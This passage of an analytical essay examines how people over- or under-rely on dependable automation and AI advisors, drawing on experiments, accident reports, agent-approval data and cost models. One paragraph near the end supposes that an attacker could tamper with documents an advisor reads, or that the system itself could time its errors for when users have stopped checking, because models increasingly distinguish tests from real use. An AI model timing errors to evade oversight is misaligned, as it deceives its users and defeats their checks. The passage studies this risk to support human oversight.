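Language models answer in ordinary prose, which adds a difficulty that a mark on an X-ray doesn't have. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues argue in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (2025) that the models' invented facts appear in the same confident language as true ones, so users may take polished writing for reliability. The models' answers also tend to agree with users, and a wrong answer is harder to spot when it matches what the user already believes. An answer can also be partly right, so a user who checks one correct sentence may wrongly assume the rest is correct too.

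In the emissions experiment, how often people corrected a wrong suggestion depended heavily on the type of error. Beck's team modelled the wrong suggestions on errors that language models had made in the same task. People corrected 82% of those with a misspelled or invented number and about 77% of those with a real number from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of those where they had to understand the reporting rules to see the mistake. In one table, the suggestion was right but looked wrong to anyone who didn't know two ways of measuring emissions from electricity, and only 21% of people judged it correctly.

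In the terms of the checking rule, a check had about an 80% chance of finding an error that people could spot by comparing two numbers, and about a 30% chance of finding one that required understanding. Average time per case was nearly the same for right and wrong suggestions, so people evidently didn't slow down much when they met a mistake. If language models make fewer simple slips as they improve, a larger share of their remaining errors may be ones people rarely catch. Users could then catch a smaller share of errors without becoming less careful.

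In a randomised trial that Sánchez describes, doctors worked through written medical cases with or without access to GPT-4, a model that newer ones have since far surpassed. Those with access scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The doctors therefore gained almost nothing from an advisor that outperformed them, perhaps because they disbelieved its answers or asked it the wrong questions.

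Other professionals have been too willing to follow a model. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) cites a field experiment with 758 consultants in which AI assistance lowered performance by 19 percentage points on tasks beyond the AI's abilities. Sánchez also describes a trial in which a model's wrong advice misled doctors even though they had training in how such systems work and fail.

These results are consistent with each other. People who can't tell good advice from bad will reject some of the good and accept some of the bad, and which mistake does more harm depends on how often the advisor is right. Rejecting advice was the bigger risk for the doctors, because GPT-4 gave them mostly good advice, while the consultants got mostly bad advice and were more at risk from accepting it. None of these experiments lasted long enough to show whether people check a language model less after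 months of good answers.

### Rejecting good advice

People can reject an AI's advice for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025) describes an experiment in which participants knew that the AI was right 85% of the time, while their own answers were right only about 25% of the time. The group with more reason to worry about how using the AI would make them look followed its advice 4.5 percentage points less often, and their accuracy fell from 80.9% to 78.2%.

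The fall in accuracy matches a simple calculation. Each time a participant replaced the AI's answer with her own, she gave up an 85% chance of being right for a 25% chance, a loss of 60 percentage points. Doing this in an extra 4.5% of cases lowers accuracy by 2.7 points. Participants who rejected advice were evidently no better than chance at spotting the AI's wrong answers. The loss would be smaller for someone whose own judgement was nearly as good as the AI's.

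Dell'Acqua's recruiters also rejected good advice. They were told that the almost perfect AI had been right in more than 99% of cases, and they had eight practice applications to confirm it, but they still rejected about 15% of its recommendations. More experienced recruiters seem to have gained less from this AI than less experienced ones, probably because they overruled it more often.

A 2015 study by Dietvorst and colleagues, cited by Beck and colleagues, found that people became more averse to algorithms after seeing them err, even when the algorithms did better than humans overall. This fits the second meaning of "first-failure effect", that the first failure strongly influences how people use a system afterwards. In Victor Riley's letters-and-numbers task, by contrast, students kept using the aid after it failed.

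One difference between these results and the emissions experiment is whether people learned of the error. Someone who compares an algorithm's forecast with the outcome will almost certainly notice a mistake, but someone who checks a table without feedback may see one without knowing it. The order in which people see a system's strengths and weaknesses may also matter. Beck and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Nourani and colleagues in which people relied on a system more, and made more errors, if they saw its strengths first. The much larger emissions experiment found no such effect, so it would be premature to conclude that early errors generally make people more careful.

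Dell'Acqua's practice rounds could have been a good test of how seeing an error affects later checking. Recruiters got feedback on eight applications, so on average they would see about one error from the 85% accurate AI and two from the 75% accurate AI. If chance had given some recruiters an error and others none, comparing those who used the same AI would have shown the error's effect. His paper compares only the different AIs, which doesn't separate the effect of the stated accuracy from the effect of the errors recruiters saw.

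Rejecting advice is also different from checking it. After an error, a user might open the source and confirm the next answer. This takes time, but she still benefits from good advice. Or she might ignore the AI and trust her own judgement, which is worse if the AI is usually right. An experiment that records only whether people follow the advice can't distinguish a user who rejected it after checking from one who ignored it.

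### Remedies and what they cost

One proposed remedy is to have people form their own judgement before they see the AI's. Siddique theorises about why this might help engineers who look for hazards in a new machine. An engineer who starts from an AI's list may think only of similar hazards, spend her time verifying the list instead of looking for what it lacks, and doubt her own findings when they aren't on it. If she works alone first, the list can't shape her initial search. Siddique estimates that people who start from the list spend 60% to 70% of their effort verifying it, but he didn't measure this.

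Suppose an engineer working alone finds 70% of hazards, an AI finds 60%, and whether one finds a hazard is unrelated to whether the other does. If they work separately and combine their lists, they find 88%. Now suppose she reads the AI's list first and becomes less than half as likely to find whatever it missed, roughly the drop from 46% to 21% in the mammography experiment. Together they find about 73%, hardly more than she would have found alone. Working separately takes longer, because she also has to search for the hazards that the AI would have found for her.

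Independent opinions are useful because they can differ, but resolving the differences takes time. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* summarises ScreenTrustCAD, a trial in which an AI replaced one of the two radiologists who read each mammogram independently. The programme found about as many cancers as before, but the number of cases in which someone had to settle a disagreement rose by 38%.

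Wrong advice can still mislead people who decide before seeing it. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a study of X-ray interpretation, participants gave an answer before and after they saw the AI's. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong. Students' accuracy rose by 13.0 points and fell by 9.6. On these figures, an AI would improve students' accuracy on average if it was right more than about 42% of the time, and that of the participants as a whole if it was right more than about 26% of the time. The study had no group that saw the AI's answer first, so it can't show how much deciding first protected anyone.

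Another remedy is to mark the passages that are most likely to be wrong. Ibrahim and colleagues report that signs of uncertainty affect how much people rely on AI, but that reliable estimates of uncertainty are harder to calculate for language models than for older systems that predict a single outcome. Like the confidence displays for pilots, these marks help only if they tend to fall on the errors. Suppose a model marks a fifth of its passages, and these contain 70% of its errors. A reader who checks only the marked passages, and finds 80% of the errors in them, will catch 56% of all errors with a fifth of the effort. If she checked every passage equally well, she would catch 80%. Marks could therefore help a reader who doesn't have time to check everything, but they could lead a reader who does have time to miss errors she would otherwise have caught.

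Designers can also add *friction*, meaning extra steps that make people slow down, but its effect depends on which choice requires the extra steps. In the emissions experiment, half of the volunteers had to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected a suggestion, while the others only had to say that it was wrong. Those who had to supply the figure made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong suggestions. Beck and colleagues emphasise this harm in their abstract, but the same people also rejected fewer correct suggestions, and their overall accuracy was no lower (68% compared with 66% in a simple comparison). When an AI is usually right, adding steps to rejection could be worthwhile because it discourages needless corrections, but it would also make the rare errors more likely to get through.

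In the same experiment, offering half of the volunteers a £0.75 bonus for being among the most accurate 10% made no clear difference to their accuracy. The bonus was small, and most people had little chance of winning it. It also couldn't help anyone recognise an error if they lacked the knowledge to do so.

An employer could also plant known errors among an AI's real answers, both to measure how many of the errors people catch and to remind them that the AI makes mistakes. In the emissions experiment, which comes close to testing the reminder, three wrong suggestions at the start did not improve later accuracy when people received no feedback on them. By contrast, the process-control students who trained with missed alarms, and learned afterwards what they had overlooked, became much better at noticing later ones. Feedback may therefore be essential if planted errors are to improve people's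 detection as well as measure it.

Planting errors would take little extra time if the AI were very reliable. Suppose it makes one real error in 1,000 answers and an employer adds 20 false answers. People would have 2% more answers to review, but errors would be about twenty times as common, which should also weaken the low-prevalence effect. If people catch 70% of the planted errors, they will miss six, which the employer must be certain to remove before anyone acts on them. The measured catch rate would also be too high if the planted errors were easier to see than real ones. In the emissions experiment, an employer who planted only misspelled numbers would have concluded that people caught 82% of errors, even though they missed more than two-thirds of those that broke the reporting rules.

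## Accident reports and records of automation in use

Accident reports can show what happened when reliable automation failed in real use rather than in an experiment. Three accidents, one with an airliner, one with a cruise ship and one with a test car, are often cited as cases of complacency, though the people involved made quite different mistakes.

### Eastern Flight 401

On the night of 29 December 1972, an Eastern Air Lines jet was preparing to land at Miami when the green light that confirms the nose wheel is locked down did not come on. The crew broke off the approach, climbed to 2,000 feet and switched on the autopilot while they worked on the light. Six minutes later the aircraft crashed in the Everglades. The crash killed 99 people, and two survivors later died of their injuries, according to the *Aircraft Accident Report, Eastern Air Lines, Inc., L-1011, N310EA* (1973) by the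 US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB).

The autopilot had stopped holding the aircraft's altitude. The US aviation regulator, the FAA, attributes this in *Lockheed Model L-1011* to an accidental disconnection that the crew didn't notice. The flight instruments would have shown the descent, but the NTSB concluded that the crew failed to monitor them during the last four minutes. A half-second chime sounded 94 seconds before the crash, when the aircraft was 250 feet from its selected altitude, but nobody in the cockpit remarked on it. The first officer didn't say that something had happened to the altitude until seven seconds before impact.

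An air traffic controller also had a warning about half a minute before the crash, when he saw a height of 900 feet on his radar display. He asked the crew how things were coming along. They replied that they wanted to turn back to the airport, and he cleared them to do so. He testified that the display often showed momentary errors, so he would have needed more than one such reading before acting.

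This accident shows that several people can miss a failure, but it is weak evidence that a long faultless record made them careless. The crew had been using the autopilot for only a few minutes on that approach, and three of them and a maintenance specialist in the cockpit were absorbed in the faulty light, much like the students who missed engine failures while doing two other tasks. They may also have trusted the autopilot too much, but distraction alone could explain why they missed the failure. An airline could guard against both problems by giving one pilot the sole job of flying while the others deal with a fault.

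### The grounding of the *Royal Majesty*

The officers of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* had much longer to discover their mistake. The ship ran aground near Nantucket on 10 June 1995 with 1,509 people aboard, about 17 miles from where the officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million, according to the NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997).

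The day before, about 52 minutes after the ship left Bermuda, its GPS receiver had lost the satellite signal because an antenna cable had come apart, according to a letter from the NTSB (1997). The receiver switched to *dead reckoning*, which estimates a position from speed and heading without correcting for drift. The receiver marked its data as invalid, but the autopilot's designers hadn't programmed it to recognise the change. Wind and sea then pushed the ship off course for more than 33 hours.

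The officers plotted their position on a chart every hour, and the master often visited or telephoned the bridge to ask about progress. But the plotted positions came from the GPS, and the map on the radar display also depended on it, so the master could not detect a GPS error by comparing the two. A researcher who counted only how often the officers checked their position would have missed this problem.

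The officers could have checked the GPS against Loran-C, an independent navigation system that uses radio signals from land. The second officer told the NTSB that he didn't normally do this. The chief officer said he had compared the two at 5 and 6 p.m. on the day of the grounding and found them about a mile apart. If the ship drifted steadily, the GPS position would have been about 14 miles off by then, so his account is hard to believe unless the Loran-C reading was also wrong.

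The officers also interpreted other evidence to fit the GPS position. The chief officer expected to pass a buoy marking the entrance to the shipping lanes. When a radar target appeared at the expected time and place, he took it to be the buoy, though glare from the setting sun kept him from seeing it. He later told the master that the ship had passed the buoy, without mentioning that he hadn't seen it. After dark, lookouts reported yellow and red lights that should have raised doubts, but the second officer took no action.

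This looks more like automation bias than a simple failure to check. The NTSB blamed overreliance on the automation, the officers' training, the design of the bridge system and the second officer's failure to respond to the clues. Plotting the position every half hour instead of every hour would not have revealed the error, because the plotted positions came from the GPS. The officers needed to compare the GPS with an independent source.

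### The death in Tempe

In the third accident, the operator could have seen the danger by looking through the windscreen. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The automated driving system was controlling the car, and an operator sat in the driver's seat to supervise it. The official report is the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

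The system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but never correctly identified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path, according to NTSB findings quoted in Bus & Motorcoach News' *Plenty of blame for pedestrian fatality involving experimental autonomous vehicle*. Video from inside the car showed the operator looking for an extended period towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. The NTSB found that she had been operating the car for only about 19 minutes.

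The system's mistake lasted less than six seconds, and the operator was looking away for much of that time. In Volvo's test-track experiments, most drivers who were watching the road avoided an obstacle when they had about three seconds to react. This suggests an attentive operator would have had a reasonable chance of avoiding the pedestrian, although in the dark she might have seen the pedestrian later than the car's sensors did.

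The NTSB also faulted Uber for overseeing its operators poorly and lacking adequate ways to counter their automation complacency. Here the term describes behavior that investigators could observe, because the camera had recorded where the operator looked. They didn't have to infer from the crash that she wasn't watching the road.

### Why incident reports don't give a rate

Mosier and colleagues (1994) examined reports in NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System and found that 77% of suspected overreliance incidents involved a probable vigilance failure. The percentage applies only to incidents in which someone already suspected overreliance, and a monitoring lapse is one of the main reasons to suspect it. It therefore doesn't measure how often pilots miss automation failures or how often complacency causes incidents.

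To calculate a detection rate, a researcher needs to know how many failures people caught as well as how many they missed. Suppose one airline's automation fails 1,000 times a year and its crews catch 990 of the failures. Another airline's automation fails 20 times and its crews catch 10. If crews report only the failures they miss, both airlines will produce 10 reports, even though the detection rates are 99% and 50%.

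Pilots do report some failures they caught, but probably a smaller share than of the failures they missed. A crew that notices the autopilot drifting and corrects it may think nothing worth reporting has happened, while a crew that flies through its assigned altitude has more reason to file a report, partly because doing so can protect them from some penalties.

The reports also leave out the hours in which nothing failed, so they don't show whether ten missed failures occurred in 10,000 flights, which would be alarming, or in 10 million, which might not be. Investigators usually study only the day of the accident, not how often people checked the automation on ordinary days.

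Accident reports can still show how a failure escaped notice, and sometimes they reveal a mechanism that doesn't appear in experiments. People in the gauge experiments had accurate raw information and only had to look at it, whereas the officers of the *Royal Majesty* looked often but were checking the wrong information.

### Whether "complacency" explains an accident

The safety researcher Sidney Dekker and his colleagues have argued that "complacency" is a new label for an outcome, applied after the fact. In *Human Factors and Folk Models* (2004), Dekker and Erik Hollnagel criticized researchers for defining complacency with similar labels, such as overconfidence or self-satisfaction, without describing a mechanism that produces it. An investigator who knows that a crew missed something can always say they were complacent, and no evidence could show otherwise.

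For example, the officers of the *Royal Majesty* may have relied on the GPS in the same way on earlier voyages, when it worked and they arrived safely. If investigators call that behaviour complacent only after a voyage on which the GPS fails, the label adds nothing to the fact that the ship ran aground. The label may also distract them from the autopilot's failure to recognise invalid data.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied in 2008 that trust in automation and related concepts, including complacency, have strong support from experiments. They argued that researchers can measure these concepts separately from the outcomes they are meant to explain and use them to make predictions that could prove false. For example, a researcher can record how often people look at a gauge while the automation is working, then test whether those who look less often are more likely to miss the automation's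 next failure.

This shows that the concept of complacency isn't inherently circular, but its use in an accident report still can be. The AutoCAMS researchers could score people's checking before the aid made a mistake. The Flight 401 investigators had cockpit voice recordings and flight data, but they didn't know how often the crew had looked at their instruments on earlier flights. The Tempe investigators had video of the operator, so they could have criticised her monitoring even if no pedestrian had crossed the road.

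Before calling people complacent, an investigator can ask whether she would say so about the same behavior if the automation had worked. If not, she is probably judging them by the result.

### Drivers who use automation for weeks

Long-term studies of drivers avoid part of this problem because they record ordinary journeys as well as failures. Ian Reagan and colleagues (2021) lent cars to 20 Massachusetts drivers for four weeks. Ten had a Volvo that could control its speed and keep itself in its lane. After a month, these drivers were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement while using the system as they had been at the start. These signs included taking both hands off the wheel and handling a phone.

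This is good evidence that drivers became less engaged, though ten people are too few to say how typical the change was. It doesn't show how many automation failures they would have missed, because a driver can watch the road with their hands off the wheel or think about something else while holding it.

A 2019 study by Lex Fridman and colleagues at MIT was more reassuring. They recorded Tesla owners on their own journeys and examined how drivers took over from Autopilot, the car's partial automation. They concluded that these drivers remained functionally vigilant, meaning they responded well to the difficult situations they met. The study included owners with much more experience than laboratory volunteers.

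But a study of takeovers leaves out the times when drivers should have taken over and didn't. If the car drifted towards the edge of its lane and corrected itself before the driver noticed, a record of takeovers would not include the driver's lapse. To estimate how often drivers miss failures, researchers would have to search the whole recording for situations that needed intervention.

These two studies may be compatible. Drivers might relax on easy roads but pay attention when they expect trouble, which could be sensible if they can tell which roads are easy. Most of the danger would then come from failures on roads that look easy.

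### Experienced users of AI coding agents

Companies that run AI agents can record each time a user approves or stops an agent's action. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) includes an analysis of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, which can edit files and run commands on a user's computer. At the time, the agent asked for permission before each action by default, but users could choose to approve all actions automatically.

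Users with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen to more than 40%. But users with more experience also interrupted the agent more often while it was working, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. (A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops.)

Anthropic suggests that users supervise the agent differently as they gain experience. New users approve each action in advance, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. If so, experienced users check fewer individual actions but may not be worse supervisors. The Decoder, a news site, instead emphasised that experienced users don't intervene much more often. The rate rises by only four percentage points, but that is an 80% increase over the starting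 rate.

The reasons for interrupting matter more than the size of the increase. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users stepped in 32% of the time to correct the agent or give it missing technical information, and 17% of the time because it was slow, stuck or doing too much. In other cases they already had enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves. If experienced users interrupted for the same reasons in the same proportions, they would correct or inform the agent in only about 3% of turns.

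We also don't know how often the agent was wrong. Suppose it makes a mistake in 10% of a new user's turns, and she interrupts half of those. If she later gives it harder work and it makes mistakes in 18% of turns, her interruption rate will rise from 5% to 9% even if she still catches only half the mistakes. Anthropic mentions harder tasks as a possible explanation. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have differed from the others from the start, so the trend may not show how any one person changed.

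Approving actions automatically can be reasonable when errors are easy to undo. In a separate sample of agents built by Anthropic's customers, only 0.8% of actions appeared to be irreversible. Programmers can also test code after an agent writes it, so checking every intermediate step is less important. These reasons are much weaker when an action can't be undone, such as deleting the only copy of a database.

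Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that when users have to approve every action, they approve 97% of the agent's permission requests, but they reject 39% of the plans it presents. Anthropic took the first figure as a sign that many users click without reading, but it could equally mean that most requests are safe. If only one request in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer who rejects only dangerous requests will approve 99.9% of all requests.

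The same publication describes a more informative experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

The agent waited for an answer each time, so these testers couldn't skip the checking step. The decline therefore suggests that they were checking worse, not that they were asked to check less. The 97% approval rate doesn't distinguish between the two. So counting approvals, like counting the hourly positions on the *Royal Majesty*, can greatly overstate how much protection people provide.

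The low detection rate may not apply to people working on their own projects, because the testers used a test environment where they had little to lose. Those who reached 50 requests may also have been the ones who clicked fastest, or may have been tired, so the decline doesn't prove that a run of safe requests made them careless. Anthropic published the results to justify replacing most manual approvals with an automatic check, which is a reason to want an independent replication.

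### Code review after a company adopts AI

Supervision can also decline because there is too much to supervise. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. The researchers analysed 196,212 *pull requests* made between January 2024 and April 2026. These are proposed changes to the company's code, which a colleague would normally review before they became part of the product.

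AI wrote almost none of the changes at the start and about 90% by the end. The number of changes grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. The share of changes that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The share that AI reviewed automatically rose from about 19% to 84%.

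These percentages don't show how much the total workload grew, so the table applies them to a company that used to produce 100 changes and now produces 310.

| Human review | Changes before | Changes after |
|---|---|---|
| With a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approval without a comment | 50 | 146 |
| None | 11 | 99 |

So people commented on more changes in total, but nine times as many changes went through with no human review. The typical reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout, while the number she approved without comment roughly doubled. The log doesn't show whether she was reading less carefully or the changes needed fewer comments.

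Reviewers showed little sign of being easier on the AI's work than on their colleagues'. When He and colleagues compared changes by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size, AI-written changes were about as likely as other changes to get a human review. They also received about 9% more comments and took about 20% longer from first review to approval or closure. The company's label for AI-written changes may be imperfect, but this pattern fits reviewer overload better than excessive trust in AI.

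The company also chose to let some changes through with only automatic review and approval. That was a decision about how to use people's time, so complacency among individual reviewers doesn't explain it. It could even be the right decision if the automatic reviewer catches most serious errors, but He and colleagues didn't measure how many it caught.

The share of changes that reversed earlier ones fell slightly. Programmers were also no more likely to follow AI-written changes with bug fixes, rather than new features, than they were after other changes. This is some evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. However, He and colleagues warn that these measures can miss defects, service failures and code that is hard to maintain. The measures also depend on someone discovering a problem, which may take longer when fewer people have read the code.

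## What the findings predict for users of dependable AI advisors

Most of the evidence so far comes from people who supervised gauges, radar displays or simulated plants. Applying it to someone who asks an AI advisor for answers all day requires four premises:

- Users check an advisor less as the record they observe improves.
- Other work competes for their attention.
- A check could reveal the error.
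- The advisor's errors resemble those that people missed in the experiments.

If all four hold, users of a dependable advisor should miss many of its rare errors through complacency. If only the third fails, they will still miss errors, but checking more won't help them.

### How well the premises hold

The record users observe can differ a lot from the advisor's actual record. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had students answer reasoning questions and then discuss five of them with a language model. The researchers told the model which answers to argue for. In their third experiment, the model was right about the first four questions for some students and wrong about all four for others. On the fifth, it always argued against an answer the student had got right, with 95% confidence on average. The table shows how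 many students switched to the wrong answer after the conversation.

| The model's first four answers | Students who learned the correct answers | Students who got no feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All correct | 67% | 38% |
| All wrong | 21% | 48% |

The model's record made no significant difference when students got no feedback. Students who got feedback learned to resist a model that kept being wrong, but feedback also seems to have made them more likely to accept a good model's one error. When they knew the first four answers were correct, 67% accepted the error, compared with 38% when they didn't. Jones and colleagues stress that trust in these models starts high and falls with evidence of errors, but this comparison suggests that evidence of accuracy can also raise it. The experiment used a very short record of four answers, and it measured acceptance rather than checking because the students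 weren't supposed to look anything up.

People seem to check less as a session goes on. In *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (2026), a user study of planning with AI agents, participants often checked intermediate results early but less often in the second half, while their trust rose. They were also getting tired and rushing to finish, so the system's good record may not have been the reason they checked less.

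The second premise, that other work competes for attention, holds in many offices. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output, points out that reviewers can't do their job properly once there are more outputs than they have time to check. Suppose a reviewer has 30 hours a week and needs half an hour per document, so she can review 60 properly. If AI raises the number to 120, she has to skip half of them or halve her time on each. Suppose also that 5% of the documents contain an error and her detection rate falls from 80% to 30%. The number of errors she catches each week then falls from 2.4 to 1.8, while the number she misses rises from 0.6 to 4.2. An employer who counts only the errors she reports would think the documents had improved.

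Users who check an advisor's work can still miss its errors if they run the wrong checks. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a controlled study in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent. They felt confident but missed silent defects because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would expose a particular fault. Their failure was closer to that of the *Royal Majesty*'s officers, who plotted the wrong position every hour, than to that of an operator who ignores a gauge.

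AI advisors make errors like the silent misses in the gauge experiments. Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, created 64 radiology scenarios, each with a lung nodule and a separate, dangerous finding such as air trapped around a lung. Four language models nearly always mentioned the dangerous finding when asked to report everything significant, but in only 8% to 53% of cases when asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule. The scenarios were artificial, but the drop was large. A doctor who read only the answer would have no sign that anything was missing, whereas the operator's gauge showed the fault. In a smaller test, a separate open-ended review recovered every omitted finding, so asking a broader question may be an easy way to catch such omissions.

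### When a check costs as much as the work

An operator can read a gauge in half a second, but a user may have to read a whole contract to check an AI's summary of it, which is the work she hoped to avoid. One person interviewed for *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is* (2026) stopped using language models to find research manuscripts because sorting the real ones from the invented ones took at least as long as searching without a model. A user who accepts such answers unchecked isn't necessarily complacent, since her only real alternative may be to do without the advisor.

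*Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research in which explanations reduced overreliance when they made checking an answer easy compared with solving the task alone. The cost of checking also matters in a mathematical model by an independent researcher, Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*. Lijo treats checking as a search in which the chance of finding an error rises with the time spent:

chance of finding the error = 1 − e^(−V/κ)

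Here *V* is the number of minutes the user spends checking and *κ* is the average time it takes to find an error if there is one. Suppose κ is 5 minutes, repairing an error takes 10 minutes, and a missed error leads to 600 minutes of lost time later. A user who knows the advisor's error rate should then stop checking once that rate is below 5 ÷ (600 − 10), or about 0.85%. Above that rate, she should check just long enough that the errors she misses make up 0.85% of all answers, whatever the advisor's error rate. A better advisor therefore saves her time, but it reduces the number of errors she misses only once its error rate is below 0.85%.

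When each check takes a fixed amount of effort, undetected errors jump once a user stops checking. This jump doesn't occur in Lijo's model because the user can reduce her checking gradually. She would spend about nine minutes checking each answer from a 95% reliable advisor and none on one from a 99.5% reliable advisor, and her undetected failure rate would fall from 0.85% to 0.5%. The model uses no data from people, but it gives designers a reason to make answers easier to check. If finding an error took half as long, the threshold would halve, and so would the errors that got past someone who was still checking.

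Users may also learn about errors late or never. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026), a two-week study of eight people, some could judge an answer almost at once by running code the model had written. Advice about a career might take years to prove wrong, and even then other causes could explain the result. Wickens points out in *Black Swans, Complacency and Automation Bias* that errors can also be so rare that a typical user never experiences one. At 99.5% reliability, though, someone who asks ten questions a day would get a wrong answer about every 20 working days, so her bigger problem is probably recognising it.

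### Errors that cross topics and users

The engine-monitoring routine did one job, but a language model may answer questions about code, tax and medicine in the same confident tone. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) notes that users who can't check answers in a particular field have little way to judge them. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes AI performance as "jagged" because leading systems do well at some difficult tasks but fail at simpler ones. Someone who has learned to trust an advisor's code may therefore trust its tax advice too much.

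Suppose the user thinks 1% of the advisor's tax answers are wrong when 10% are. Under Lijo's model and the costs above, she would save about 12 minutes per task but lose 33.5 minutes overall once someone had dealt with the extra errors. If she had overestimated the error rate tenfold, she would have lost only about 7 minutes. An update that makes the advisor less accurate can cause the same underestimate if the user's trust doesn't change.

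When thousands of people use one model, a single fault can give all of them the same wrong answer. The average loss per person may not change, but the losses arrive together. Users may also be able to protect each other, since anyone who notices the fault could warn the rest. If ten users each have a 20% chance of noticing it, independently of one another, there is an 89% chance that at least one will. But *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) argues that people who look for similarly rare targets can develop the same bias, in which case adding more reviewers helps less.

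Asking a second model is also a weaker safeguard than it seems. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors. A second model can still expose a mistake on any question it gets right.

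Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, found a correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of models from three companies. Part of that correlation comes from the method, which compares every forecast with the same yes-or-no outcome. Two forecasters who always answered 50%, for example, would have perfectly correlated errors. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that results like this depend on what a researcher counts as independence. Spiro found no clear sign that the models' errors had spread to skilled human forecasters, but the study had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated.

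A clean record suggests that an advisor's random errors are rare, but it doesn't rule out deliberately timed errors. An attacker could wait until users have stopped checking, then tamper with the documents the advisor reads. In principle, the system could time its own errors the same way, and Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use. Users can make this harder by continuing to check some answers at random, provided neither the attacker nor the system can tell which ones, but they could still miss a single well-timed error.

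### An advisor that improves from 95% to 99.5%

Suppose a user gets 1,000 answers from an advisor that is right 95% of the time. She checks every answer, at a cost of $2 each, and her checks catch 80% of the errors. Each error she misses costs $200. An update then makes the advisor right 99.5% of the time, and she starts checking only one answer in four, chosen at random.

| Per 1,000 answers | 95% reliable | 99.5% reliable |
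|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 50 | 5 |
| Share of wrong answers she catches | 80% | 20% |
| Wrong answers she misses | 10 | 4 |
| Cost of checking | $2,000 | $500 |
| Cost of missed errors | $2,000 | $800 |
| Total cost | $4,000 | $1,300 |

After the update, she catches a much smaller share of the errors but misses fewer overall, and her total cost falls by two-thirds.

The update can leave the user worse off if it removes only minor errors. Suppose that one answer in every 1,000 is severely wrong, both before and after the update. When she checked everything, she had a 20% chance of missing that error, and now she has an 80% chance. She is worse off after the update if a severe error costs more than $4,700. If it costs $20,000, her expected cost per 1,000 answers rises from about $8,000 to about $17,000.

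If she had kept checking everything, her expected cost would have fallen to about $6,200. The loss comes from checking too little for the stakes, not from the improvement itself. Under the checking rule she would keep checking, but only if she knew that severe errors were as common as before, which she can't learn from a headline reliability of 99.5%.

### Six predictions

These predictions are about people who regularly use an AI advisor at work. Each percentage is a rough judgement of how likely the prediction is to hold up in a good test.

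1. Users who learn that an advisor's answers were correct will check its later answers less. Experiments with alarms and recruiters point this way, and the feedback results from Jones and colleagues suggest a similar change in acceptance. Confidence: 85%.

2. When reliability rises from 95% to 99.5%, users will catch a smaller share of errors, but the undetected failure rate will fall. Even users who caught nothing would miss errors in only 0.5% of cases at the higher reliability, so the rate can rise only if they previously caught more than 90% of errors. In the emissions experiment, people caught between 31% and 82%, depending on the type of error. Confidence: 80%. The rate could go either way after a smaller improvement, such as from 98% to 99%.

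3. After discovering an advisor's first error, users will check more and catch more errors of the same kind. *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (2026) reviews evidence that visible errors reduce trust and reliance, and process-control students became much better at noticing missed alarms after their first. But the wider evidence on first failures is mixed, and some users may ignore the advisor instead of checking it. Confidence: 70%.

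4. After several hundred more correct answers, checking will return most of the way to its level before the error. Trust recovered slowly after faults in Lee and Moray's simulated plant. In the AutoCAMS experiment, however, students who had seen a wrong diagnosis were still checking more carefully at the end of a two-hour session. Confidence: 60%.

5. If an update makes an advisor worse, users who get no warning or feedback won't check more. Without feedback, the students in the experiment by Jones and colleagues accepted a wrong answer about as readily after four wrong answers as after four correct ones. The prediction could fail if the new errors were obvious. Confidence: 80%.

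6. Linking each answer to the exact passage that supports it will reduce undetected errors more than a general warning that the advisor can be wrong. General warnings did little for process-control students or Volvo's drivers. By contrast, Wickens counts 12 of 15 studies in which making automation more transparent, for example by showing its raw data, reduced the harm from its failures. But users might treat the presence of a link as proof and never open it. Confidence: 75%.

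### Why the analogy might fail

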